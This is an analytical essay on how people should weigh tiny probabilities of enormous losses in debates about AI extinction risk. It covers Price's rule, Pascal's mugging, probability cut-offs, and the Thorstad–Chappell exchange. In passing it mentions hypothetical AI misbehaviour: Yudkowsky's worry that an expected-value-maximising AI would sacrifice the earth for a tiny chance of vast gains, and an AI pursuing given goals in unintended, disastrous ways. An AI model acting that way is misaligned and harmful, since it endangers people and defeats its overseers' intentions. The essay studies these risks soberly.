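Compton's supposed limit of three in a million reflects the common view that the bigger a disaster would be, the smaller the chance of it we should accept. Huw Price turned this view into a general rule in 2023, in a dispute with *Nature*'s editors.

In March of that year, many leading AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By the summer, people in the White House and Downing Street were discussing whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes its main points in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The editors called "narratives about existential risks" fearmongering and contrasted them with serious, constructive discussion of "actual risks".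 They said that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the real issues, like a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought it suited technology firms, since the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation.

The editors could believe all this without thinking that the probability of extinction was zero. Attention is limited, and talk about extinction does damage if it crowds out talk about harms that AI is already causing. "Not constructive" may also mean that the talk does nothing to reduce the risk, however large it is.

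Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drafted a reply within a month, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023), and later reworked it alone as *Big Bang, Low Bar*. His rule is that the worse a potential failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people find this obvious but forget it in public debate, and he hoped a slogan would remind them, as "correlation is not causation" does for another common mistake.

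To the objection about attention, Price answers that people can worry about both kinds of risk, and that any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both. He claims that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss extinction with the certainty that such a large risk requires, though he does not claim that they were wrong about how likely it is. He calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

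### The space shuttle and the airlines

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings in the booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned their managers of a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. The managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

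NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. In an appendix to the inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the NASA engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. If the managers' figure had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

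An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of seven, so Price suggests a much stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. He calculates roughly one accident per 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. This bound is about 30 times stricter than Compton's supposed limit.

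The figure is crude partly because a flight is a natural unit and AI has no equivalent. A limit of 1 in 10 million could apply to each new model, each year or each century, and these are very different limits. It is also unclear why the bar should stop falling at that figure. A plane with 200 people on board and a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing has an expected loss of 0.00002 lives. A catastrophe that kills eight billion people would have the same expected loss if its probability were 1 in 400 trillion. Price doesn't propose a bar that low, and hardly anyone would, but his rule doesn't specify how far the bar should fall.

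Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas to argue about the burden of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistake would be worse has more to prove. Price concludes that the bar for setting aside concerns about extinction is "exceedingly high", and that anyone who finds this unfair has not understood risk management.

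The examples support a slightly different claim, that the burden of proof depends on the proposed measure. A false alarm in an emergency room takes up a bed and some tests, whereas a false conviction takes away an innocent person's freedom. If the hospital's only response to chest pain were open-heart surgery, its doctors would need much more evidence before acting. Someone who says that nobody should even study a possible catastrophe has a lot to prove, and so does someone who wants to ban a useful technology because of it.

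### The break-even probability

A short calculation makes this precise. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody acts, and L the loss it would cause. A measure that costs c removes a fraction r of the risk, so it lowers the probability from p to p(1 − r). The expected loss falls from pL to p(1 − r)L, and the difference, prL, is the expected benefit of the measure. The measure is worth taking if prL is greater than c, which means that

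p > c / (rL)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. It falls as L rises, as Price's rule requires, but it also depends on what the measure costs and how well it works.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A $10 million study that leads people to remove 1 percent of the risk would break even if the probability of the catastrophe were $10 million / (0.01 × $10 trillion), or 1 in 10,000. A $100 billion restriction that removes 10 percent of the risk would break even at $100 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion), or 1 in 10. If the probability is 1 in 100, the study is a bargain and the restriction is a waste of money. The same probability can therefore be high enough to pass a threshold for discussion but too low to pass one for action.

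Both sides in the *Challenger* dispute could have used this formula. Waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm and removed nearly all the danger from cold seals, so even a small probability of failure was enough to justify the delay. Mulloy's question about April exaggerated c, because nobody had proposed waiting that long.

The formula can also express what may have worried *Nature*'s editors. If discussing extinction takes attention away from present harms, then c includes those harms. If discussion achieves nothing, r is zero and no probability is high enough. Both objections are reasonable, but they depend on evidence about what the discussion displaces and achieves, and calling the risk hypothetical doesn't provide it.

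The calculation assumes that a dollar of cost matters equally whoever pays it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of restricting the open release of AI models. The people and companies who benefit from open models would bear much of the cost, and a government would have to persuade them to make that sacrifice to reduce a speculative future risk. A restriction could pass the break-even test and still be unfair to them.

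### If the loss can be as large as one likes

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Alan Hájek recommends testing general claims on extreme cases, because that is often where they fail. The extreme case for Price's rule is an enormous L.

A loss of $10 trillion is small for this debate, because it is only about a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Eight billion lives at $1 million each would be worth $8,000 trillion, and rich countries usually value a life more highly than that. Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more. They also offer a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, for readers who give no credence to settling space or to conscious digital beings. At $1 million per life, the study and the restriction break even at these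 probabilities:

| What the loss includes | $10 million study | $100 billion restriction |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion of damage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Eight billion lives | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10¹⁴ future lives | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10²⁴ future lives | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

However large the loss L is, the restriction needs a probability 1,000 times higher than the study does, because L lowers both thresholds by the same factor. But both thresholds approach zero as L grows, and in the last row almost any scenario that nobody has ruled out would justify spending $100 billion. If people can choose L freely, they can make any scenario pass, which makes the debate trivial again.

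The largest values of L also come from small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the biggest scenario to which someone gives any credence tends to determine the whole estimate. A 0.01 percent credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives, and how the remaining credence is divided then hardly matters. They sympathise with readers who don't want the argument to depend on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they include the lower estimates.

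### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem and gave its best-known example in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation we live in to create and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. The fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger still.

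The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3^^^^3 by any ordinary tiny probability still leaves an enormous number. Preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help, because the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In a standard formal version of that preference, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Adding another arrow takes only a few bits, so it divides the probability by a modest number but makes the number of victims inconceivably larger.

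Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give the stranger five dollars. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value might have no such doubts and would sacrifice the earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives. He considered giving lower probabilities to hypotheses that would take vast amounts of computation, but called this a "hack" and doubted that it was true.

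In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retells the story as a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring back more money the next day if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the wallet's contents, which would make the deal profitable at those odds. Pascal reasonably replies that his estimate was for a modest sum, and that he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him a fortune.

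The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he both has them and would deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake was to give every promise the same probability before he had heard what it was. His first reply was better, because if the probability falls faster than the prize grows, raising the offer can't make it worth accepting. This defence often works in ordinary life, where bigger claims usually need bigger and less likely causes. Yudkowsky's example shows why it can't be a general solution, at least for someone who bases probabilities on the length of a description.

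The dialogue also resembles a common move in debates about risk. The mugger reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible" to stop him from answering zero, as a debater might use regularity. Once Pascal has named a number, the mugger chooses the stakes to fit it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post warned that giving in means "anyone can yank my chain" with a few unfounded claims and a big enough number.

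### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

One way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Condorcet suggested something like this in the eighteenth century, and Émile Borel did so in the twentieth, putting the limit for an individual at about one in a million. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the idea for decisions, whatever is at stake. The cut-off associated with him is 5 in 10¹⁶, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 51 times in a row. Bostrom's Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has the powers he claims at one in a quadrillion. That is twice the cut-off, so on that figure alone Pascal would still have lost his wallet. But his probability that the mugger has the powers and will also keep his promise is below the cut-off, so he could have kept it.

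The gap between Borel's one in a million and 5 in 10¹⁶ suggests that nobody has found a natural threshold. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Borel's limit therefore looks too high for easy precautions.

A second problem remains even if the line moves. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. This seems well worth the risk. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades,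 the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

According to Beckstead and Thomas, every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends the whole series of trades, and so recommends giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. A *timid* theory advises against at least one of the trades, however large the prize and however small the extra risk. The third kind of theory ranks each ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first, so it denies that "better than" is transitive.

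A probability cut-off makes a theory timid. If the cut-off is 5 in 10¹⁶, someone who otherwise maximised expected years of life would accept the 35,214th trade but refuse the next one, because its probability is just below the cut-off. They would refuse it even though the new ticket is worth ten times as much and is almost exactly as likely to work. Limiting how much any outcome can matter also makes a theory timid, since at some point even a much larger prize adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on value especially hard to accept for bad outcomes, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

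Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies other problems with ignoring improbable possibilities. One is that the result depends on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century and that the cut-off is one in a million. A government that considers the century as a whole will take the risk seriously. If it considers each of the century's roughly 36,500 days separately, the chance on any one day is less than 1 in 30 million, so it will ignore the risk on every day, and therefore the entire risk, even though its estimate hasn't changed.

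Someone who uses a cut-off will also be indifferent between two risks below it, even if one is much smaller and choosing it has no drawbacks. They will also ignore how bad the outcomes below the cut-off would be. Although these objections don't show that the mugger deserves the money, they do show that a cut-off can't replace judgment about which small probabilities to take seriously, because its results depend on where someone draws the line and how they divide up the future.

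### Which probability is not tiny?

Price replies that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He does grant that a practical answer to the mugger must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern.

The word "claimed" matters here, because the mugger could have claimed a high probability, such as 10 percent, as easily as one in a quadrillion. Price is right that many people who give high figures for AI risk are serious scientists, and this distinguishes them from the mugger. But then the answer to the mugging depends on the quality of their reasons, and the size of their numbers adds nothing by itself.

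Greaves and MacAskill reply in more detail. They think that, even on a highly conservative assessment, AI has at least a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the money at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This is ten times the risk of cycling 35 miles, so they conclude that a society that acted on it would not be fanatical.

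The 0.1 percent is p, the chance of the catastrophe, while the 1 in 100,000 is pr, the chance that the money makes the difference. Price answers an objection about pr with a point about p. The mugger offers Pascal a tiny chance that *handing over the wallet* will bring an enormous benefit. Similarly, a particular petition or donation against a catastrophe with a 10 percent probability could still be a Pascalian bet if it had almost no chance of changing the outcome.

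Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses this gap to construct a mugging that involves no magic. His mugger wants someone to buy him a pint, and he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action affects what happens to humanity. Even if every premise about the future is sensible, the argument is still a mugging because r is so small.

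Greaves and MacAskill recognise this difficulty for individuals. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation has a one in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and they admit people rarely act on such probabilities in ordinary life. They are inclined to trust the conclusion for society as a whole and to distrust intuitions about very small numbers. But they call the worry about fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

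The estimate of r is also the weaker of the two. Greaves and MacAskill cite surveys and arguments for p, but they say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about how much AI safety work achieves. The essay *against longtermism* quotes an earlier version of their paper, in which the same figure of 0.001 percent for $1 billion follows the word "Suppose". In the later version, the figure is the product of two estimates. They may have found good grounds for it between the two versions, but it is a little suspicious that it stayed exactly the same.

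However, the estimate is useful even without enormous stakes. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, so buying that chance for $1 billion costs $12,500 per life. That is about three times what Greaves and MacAskill assume it costs to save a life with bednets against malaria, so their claim that AI safety is the better buy depends on counting future generations. But rich governments routinely spend far more than $12,500 to save a life. If the estimate is even roughly right, they have reason to spend the $1 billion without considering 10²⁴ future beings.

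### A bar for probability, or for plausibility?

Price's rule sets how improbable a failure must be before people can ignore it, but it doesn't require a specific reason to expect the failure. Taken alone, it sets no bar for plausibility, so a scenario with no mechanism behind it could pass if the stakes were high enough.

The break-even formula shows why such a scenario shouldn't pass. It assumes that the measure reduces the risk and has no other effect on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that the measure also raises the probability of some equally terrible outcome by q. Its expected net benefit is then

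(pr − q)L − c

As L grows, c matters less, and the result depends on whether pr is greater than q. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a restriction cuts that by 10 percent, pr is 1 in 10,000. If the restriction also drives research to a less careful country, adding 1 in 5,000 to the chance of catastrophe, it does more harm than good. Raising L from eight billion lives to 10²⁴ only increases the expected harm.

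High stakes therefore don't determine which way to act, as with the dropped pencil. A tiny q is enough to cancel a tiny pr, so the smaller pr is, the better the reason for acting has to be. Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether paying the mugger would make the deaths less likely. One argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and another doubted that this holds for someone who opens with an outrageous lie for profit. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the decision depends on a question about the mugger's character that nobody can answer.

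Price is right that the required probability should fall as the stakes rise, but a warning should still need a specific reason. *Challenger* supports both points. The engineers could say which part would fail, at what temperature, what would happen to the crew, and how delaying the launch would help. Their warning would have deserved attention even if they had never estimated a probability.

Price's argument about AI relies mainly on who is worried. He names Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, and says such people are not fringe figures. Expert concern is evidence, and it may justify enough credence in the risk to warrant funding a study. But Price admits that there are major figures on both sides, and that these experts are not as close to the danger as engineers who had designed the part in question. He describes the mechanism in one sentence of a footnote, where he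 says an AI might find unintended and disastrous ways to achieve the goals people give it. The case for calling the scenario plausible has to start from that sentence, because high stakes and eminent supporters don't explain how the catastrophe would happen or what would prevent it.

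## Thorstad and Chappell: does a 1 percent chance need evidence?

Price dismissed the comparison with Pascal's mugging by saying the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. In December 2025 and January 2026, the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell disagreed publicly about who bears the burden of proof for such claims. Thorstad argued that anyone who gives a surprising claim about the future a probability of even 1 percent owes evidence for it. Chappell replied that assigning a near-zero probability is a bold claim too, and that sceptics can't assume it by default.

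Thorstad and Chappell were arguing about *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. AI was one of several threats they discussed until January, when Chappell wrote a separate argument about it.

### High risk now, low risk later

Thorstad's main target is the *time of perils hypothesis*, the view that existential risk is high today but will fall to a very low level within a few centuries and stay there. Longtermists who want to prioritize preventing extinction usually need something like this hypothesis, as a small calculation shows.

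Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, forever. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + ..., or 4. If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the sum would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ..., or 5, a gain of one century. The gain is the same for any other constant risk, because a higher risk makes removing it for a century more valuable but also shortens the expected future after that century.

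Now suppose the risk is 20 percent this century but falls 10,000-fold afterwards, to 1 in 50,000 per century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last about 50,000 more, so removing this century's 20 percent risk adds about 10,000 centuries in expectation. On these assumptions, the gain in centuries equals the factor by which the risk later falls.

In a 2022 paper, Thorstad argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. He concluded that a high level of risk today may count against giving overwhelming importance to preventing existential catastrophes.

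### One model held at 1 percent

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, objected that "probably false" is not enough for that conclusion. He argued that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes already makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99 percent of someone's credence implies. In the example, someone who gives the time of perils 1 percent and a constant risk 99 percent should expect a gain of

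0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99 centuries

The model they are almost sure of contributes less than one of those centuries. Chappell later used the term "best model fallacy" for the mistake of calculating the stakes from the most likely model alone. He cites Ord and colleagues, whose formula for flawed safety arguments works similarly.

The result depends on the 1 percent. If the credence in the time of perils is one in a million, the hypothesis adds only a hundredth of a century, for an expected gain of about 1.01 centuries. Chappell accepts this. He writes in a footnote that people are entitled to give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one, and that he dismisses Pascal's muggers this way. But he thinks the longtermist scenarios are much more credible than the muggers' promises.

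The result also depends on what else could happen. Chappell made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels the high stakes. When a commenter asked whether his claim about 1 percent was true as stated, he answered that it was true of that one possibility's contribution alone, and that other possibilities might outweigh it. The commenter replied that this doesn't require an exact opposite, because many moderate losses can add up to the same amount. So the one credible model shows that the expected stakes could be high, but people have to consider the other possibilities to find out whether they are.

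### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad responded on 26 December in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He says that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible at the outset, and that its defenders have not offered enough evidence to change this. Instead of disputing either point, he says, some of them give the hypothesis a modest-sounding probability and rely on the size of the stakes to make their case. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

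One of his examples comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who takes an estimate of 10⁵² happy future people and gives it a 0.01 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people. Lowering the odds of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives. The blogger adds that some future system might double the number of happy minds with each fixed increase in energy. He wouldn't bet on this, but "it's not impossible", and even at odds of one in a trillion it would make the expected number far larger. If there is any chance of infinitely many happy minds, the expected number is infinite.

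Thorstad's criticism is fair here. The blogger goes from "not impossible" to a number without justifying it, much as in the triviality argument, and the stakes are so large that almost any number would have supported the conclusion. Thorstad's other example, a post by Chappell, fits the description less clearly.

### Many gods and a dictator named Carol

Thorstad's first argument against the gambit is that both sides can use it. He calls this the *naming game*, and it goes back to the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. There might be a god who damns people for believing in a different god, or one who sends believers to hell and sinners to heaven for amusement. If any nonzero chance is enough, these gods count too. Thorstad thinks listing more gods on each side and adding up the totals would never settle anything, and that people have to compare how likely the gods are.

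He then invents rivals to the time of perils. In the "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and must listen to Christmas carols forever. In the "time of Carol", a dictator of that name tortures all living beings for a very long time. Thorstad says the right reply is that these are implausible, and he wants people to judge the time of perils the same way.

Chappell agrees that such rivals need comparing, since this is the exception he had already made, and he finds the carols far less credible than the perils. But Thorstad has another argument that doesn't depend on cancelling. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so out of 1,000 such hypotheses, at least 900 must each have a probability below 1 percent. People could make countless detailed claims about the far future, and Thorstad concludes that the default probability of any one of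 them is trivial. He thinks anyone who assigns a higher probability has to argue for it.

He also lists what must be true for the time of perils hypothesis to support the largest estimates. Risk must be very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century. It must fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, then stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. He does not find it obvious that the probability of all these conditions holding is near 1 percent, or even near 1 in 100,000.

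The addition is correct, but it shows only that *most* detailed futures must be improbable, not which ones. David Mathers, another commenter, gave several reasons to treat the perils differently from the carols. The carols are much more specific, just as "a crate-stacking robot nicknamed Carol will be on Mars in 2120" is more specific than "there will be cars on Mars in 2120". Longtermists have offered arguments that present risk is high, whereas nobody has argued for the carols. And people generally don't want humanity to die out, so they may work for a long time to keep the risk low, but few will ever work towards compulsory carols. Mathers considers this last difference the most important, and it is the kind of specific reason that makes a scenario plausible. But it doesn't establish a probability, and Mathers himself was far from sure that Thorstad was wrong to want a very low one.

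Thorstad says he would readily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 332 times in a row. Although nobody will defend the carols, this number needs support as much as 1 percent does. The addition argument would support it only if there were about 10¹⁰⁰ rival futures that deserved at least as much credence as the carols do.

### What it costs to repeat the move

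Thorstad allows that longtermists might get away with the gambit once, depending on the numbers. His complaint is that they use it again and again. Suppose that an argument for some project needs three independent claims: that risk will fall steeply and stay low, that the population will then grow enormously, and that people should act on tiny chances of enormous benefits. If each gets 1 percent, the chance that all three are true is

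0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. At that probability, a gain of 10,000 centuries has an expected value of a single year.

Each claim given a 1 percent chance divides the expected value by 100, so five of them would cancel an advantage of ten orders of magnitude. Eight would bring the probability down to 1 in 10¹⁶, below even the very low cut-off associated with Monton. This matters because Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the charge of fanaticism relied on the probabilities being well above any reasonable cut-off. Reflective Altruism adds that some arguments for longtermism would fail after losing even fewer orders of magnitude, because longtermist projects have to be *much* better than the alternatives if the value of the far future is to override people's other duties.

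Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent, and they may not be. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity might, if it turned out well, also be powerful enough to protect humanity from other dangers. Someone who gives the first claim 1 percent could then give the second 50 percent *if the first is true*, and the probability of both would be 0.5 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Thorstad would probably object to this example, since according to Chappell he has called the idea that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Still, anyone who multiplies the probabilities has to estimate how likely each claim is given the ones before it.

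### Chappell's replies

Chappell replied in the comments on a copy of the Reflective Altruism post, mainly objecting that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used his numbers only to illustrate how expected value works. They would be enough for readers who roughly shared his priors (credences before considering the arguments at hand), and he had not tried to persuade anyone who thought the right probability was negligible. Thorstad's 2022 paper, he said, had by contrast gone from "probably false" to a conclusion about importance, and had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" as if that settled the matter.

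Chappell then rejected Thorstad's account of who bears the burden of proof, because reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset. Chappell thinks that Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, has made a reasonable case that humanity could become stable if it survives the next few centuries. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, including what he takes to be Thorstad's near-certainty that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years. He wrote that treating one's own priors as justified until the other side has argued at length is "just stacking the deck". He thinks anyone who wants to change another person's mind should offer an argument, whichever side they are on.

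Chappell also distinguished two senses of "implausible". A house fire is implausible in the sense that one doesn't expect it, but it is probable enough to insure against. He thought that if Thorstad meant people should not assign probabilities to such claims at all, this would in effect give the claims no weight, when even a rough positive estimate can be better than zero.

Thorstad replied on 29 December that he writes for academics, who already know that uncertainty matters. He said he doesn't state his own probability for the time of perils in his papers because he hasn't given adequate grounds for one, and referees would rightly make him remove it. By calling the arguments "inconclusive", he leaves readers to decide how badly they fare. Most of his readers, he said, think less of longtermist claims than he does. One journal editor had rejected a paper of his on the grounds that the arguments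 it criticised were too poor to be worth refuting.

This explains why he gave no number, but it doesn't answer Chappell's point about the paper. As Mathers observed, an author can keep their own credence private and still tell readers that the longtermist argument fails only if the hypothesis is *extremely* improbable. Mathers looked at the paper again and agreed that it did not make this clear, though he blamed carelessness and doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood.

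Chappell also has the stronger case about his own post, since it included the footnote about vanishingly low credences two months before Thorstad criticised it. But Chappell had also written that the time of perils "can (and should)" shape judgments of expected value. In writing "should", Chappell assumed that the hypothesis deserves a non-negligible credence. The post doesn't argue for that, so Thorstad was entitled to ask why.

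### The Basic Argument for AI Safety

On 8 January, Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, set out what he called an "ultra-minimal" case for worrying about AI. It has four premises:

1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that politics or society will. It could be less than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 percent chance of it within five years.
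2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI advances without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose power to it, and this is a highly credible concern.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. Such risks call for urgent further investigation and investment in precautions. A 1 percent chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive is enough to make a risk credible.

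Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. In a footnote, he says he is leaving open what form these measures should take, and that he is addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

The argument doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis, because the eight billion people alive today are enough to make the stakes high. But its 1 percent is the probability of superintelligence, not of a catastrophe. The second premise gives no probability that superintelligence would destroy or disempower humanity, and "can't be confident" is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. If that probability is 10 percent, a 1 percent chance of superintelligence creates a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. If it is 1 percent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If only people now alive are counted, at $1 million each, the $10 million study in the earlier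 example breaks even at a risk of 1 in 8 million, so it passes easily in both cases. The $100 billion restriction breaks even at 1 in 8,000, so it passes in the first case and narrowly fails in the second. The argument is therefore strong enough for the people in Chappell's footnote, but the "precautionary measures" in his conclusion include some that it can't support without more numbers.

### Objections from the commenters

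The commenter fergusq rejected the 1 percent figure. Fergusq argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior for any one of them should be far below 1 percent, and only evidence could raise it. Fergusq saw hardly any evidence, and didn't count progress with language models as progress towards superintelligence, because the models of the time lacked abilities that general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they couldn't do and learning it efficiently.

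Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in some decades than in others, especially one when AI has just surprised nearly everyone and a fair number of experts think it could be close. Fergusq replied with an example from 1843, when Luigi Menabrea and Ada Lovelace were writing about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer, and Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what it could do. The field must have seemed to be moving very fast, but the first general-purpose digital computer was another hundred years away.

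Chappell accepted the example but disagreed about what it shows. He thought that Lovelace and Menabrea should have seen their own time as more likely than most to bring further rapid progress, even if they were 99 percent sure that progress would soon stall. He also thought it incredible to deny that the present would be among the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, or even the top 50. This suggests a way to arrive at his figure, since if superintelligence is equally likely to come out of any of 100 such periods, the chance for each is 1 percent. That is at least a reason for the number, and critics can dispute it by arguing that there will be many more such periods, or that the breakthrough could come from somewhere else entirely. Mathers, who leaned towards Chappell's side, admitted that he had no real evidence that fewer than 20 more jumps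 of the recent size were needed.

Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, complained that such figures are unfalsifiable. If one person gives superintelligence a 2 percent chance of arriving within a decade, another gives it 0.002 percent, and it doesn't arrive, both can say they were right. Bayes' rule partly supports this complaint. The first person gave non-arrival a probability of 98 percent and the second gave it nearly 100 percent, so non-arrival favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.02 to 1. Arrival, however, would favour the first by 1,000 to 1. Because a decade without superintelligence can't settle the dispute, the reasons given beforehand matter a great deal.

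Fergusq's other objections would hold even if the chance were 1 percent. One was that AI risk is no longer neglected, because large companies, governments and universities already work on it. Another was that the risk is not tractable, because nobody can do research on a technology that doesn't exist. Both concern r, the fraction of the risk that further effort would remove. That fraction is smaller if others have already done the most useful work, and zero if safety research achieves nothing.

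Chappell said that he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment on tractability. This leaves a gap in his argument, since his fourth premise infers from the size of a risk alone that we should invest in precautions. The gap is smaller for investigation, which can include finding out whether anything would help.

### The problem of grain

Any numerical threshold has a problem of *grain*, because the probability of a hypothesis depends on how broadly someone states it. For example, each period gets a low probability if we divide the future into decades, as fergusq does, but a higher one if we pick out the rare periods of great progress, as Chappell does.

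Suppose someone gives a 2 percent probability to AI destroying or disempowering humanity this century, and that this could happen in 200 equally likely, mutually exclusive ways. Each way then has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the threshold for a credible risk is 1 percent, the broad hypothesis meets it but none of the 200 detailed versions do. A critic who examines them one by one will dismiss the whole risk, even while accepting all of these probabilities. A government that looked at a century's risk one day at a time would make the same mistake. An advocate can cheat in the other direction by adding scenarios to the hypothesis until it meets the threshold.

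The time of perils hypothesis raises the same problem, but its detailed versions also differ greatly in their stakes. The credences in this table are invented, and the gains follow the earlier calculation, in which the risk this century is 20 percent.

| How far the risk falls after this century | Gain from removing this century's risk | Credence | Contribution to the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
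| Not at all | 1 century | 89% | 0.89 centuries |
| Tenfold | 10 centuries | 10% | 1 century |
| A hundredfold | 100 centuries | 0.99% | 0.99 centuries |
| 10,000-fold | 10,000 centuries | 0.01% | 1 century |

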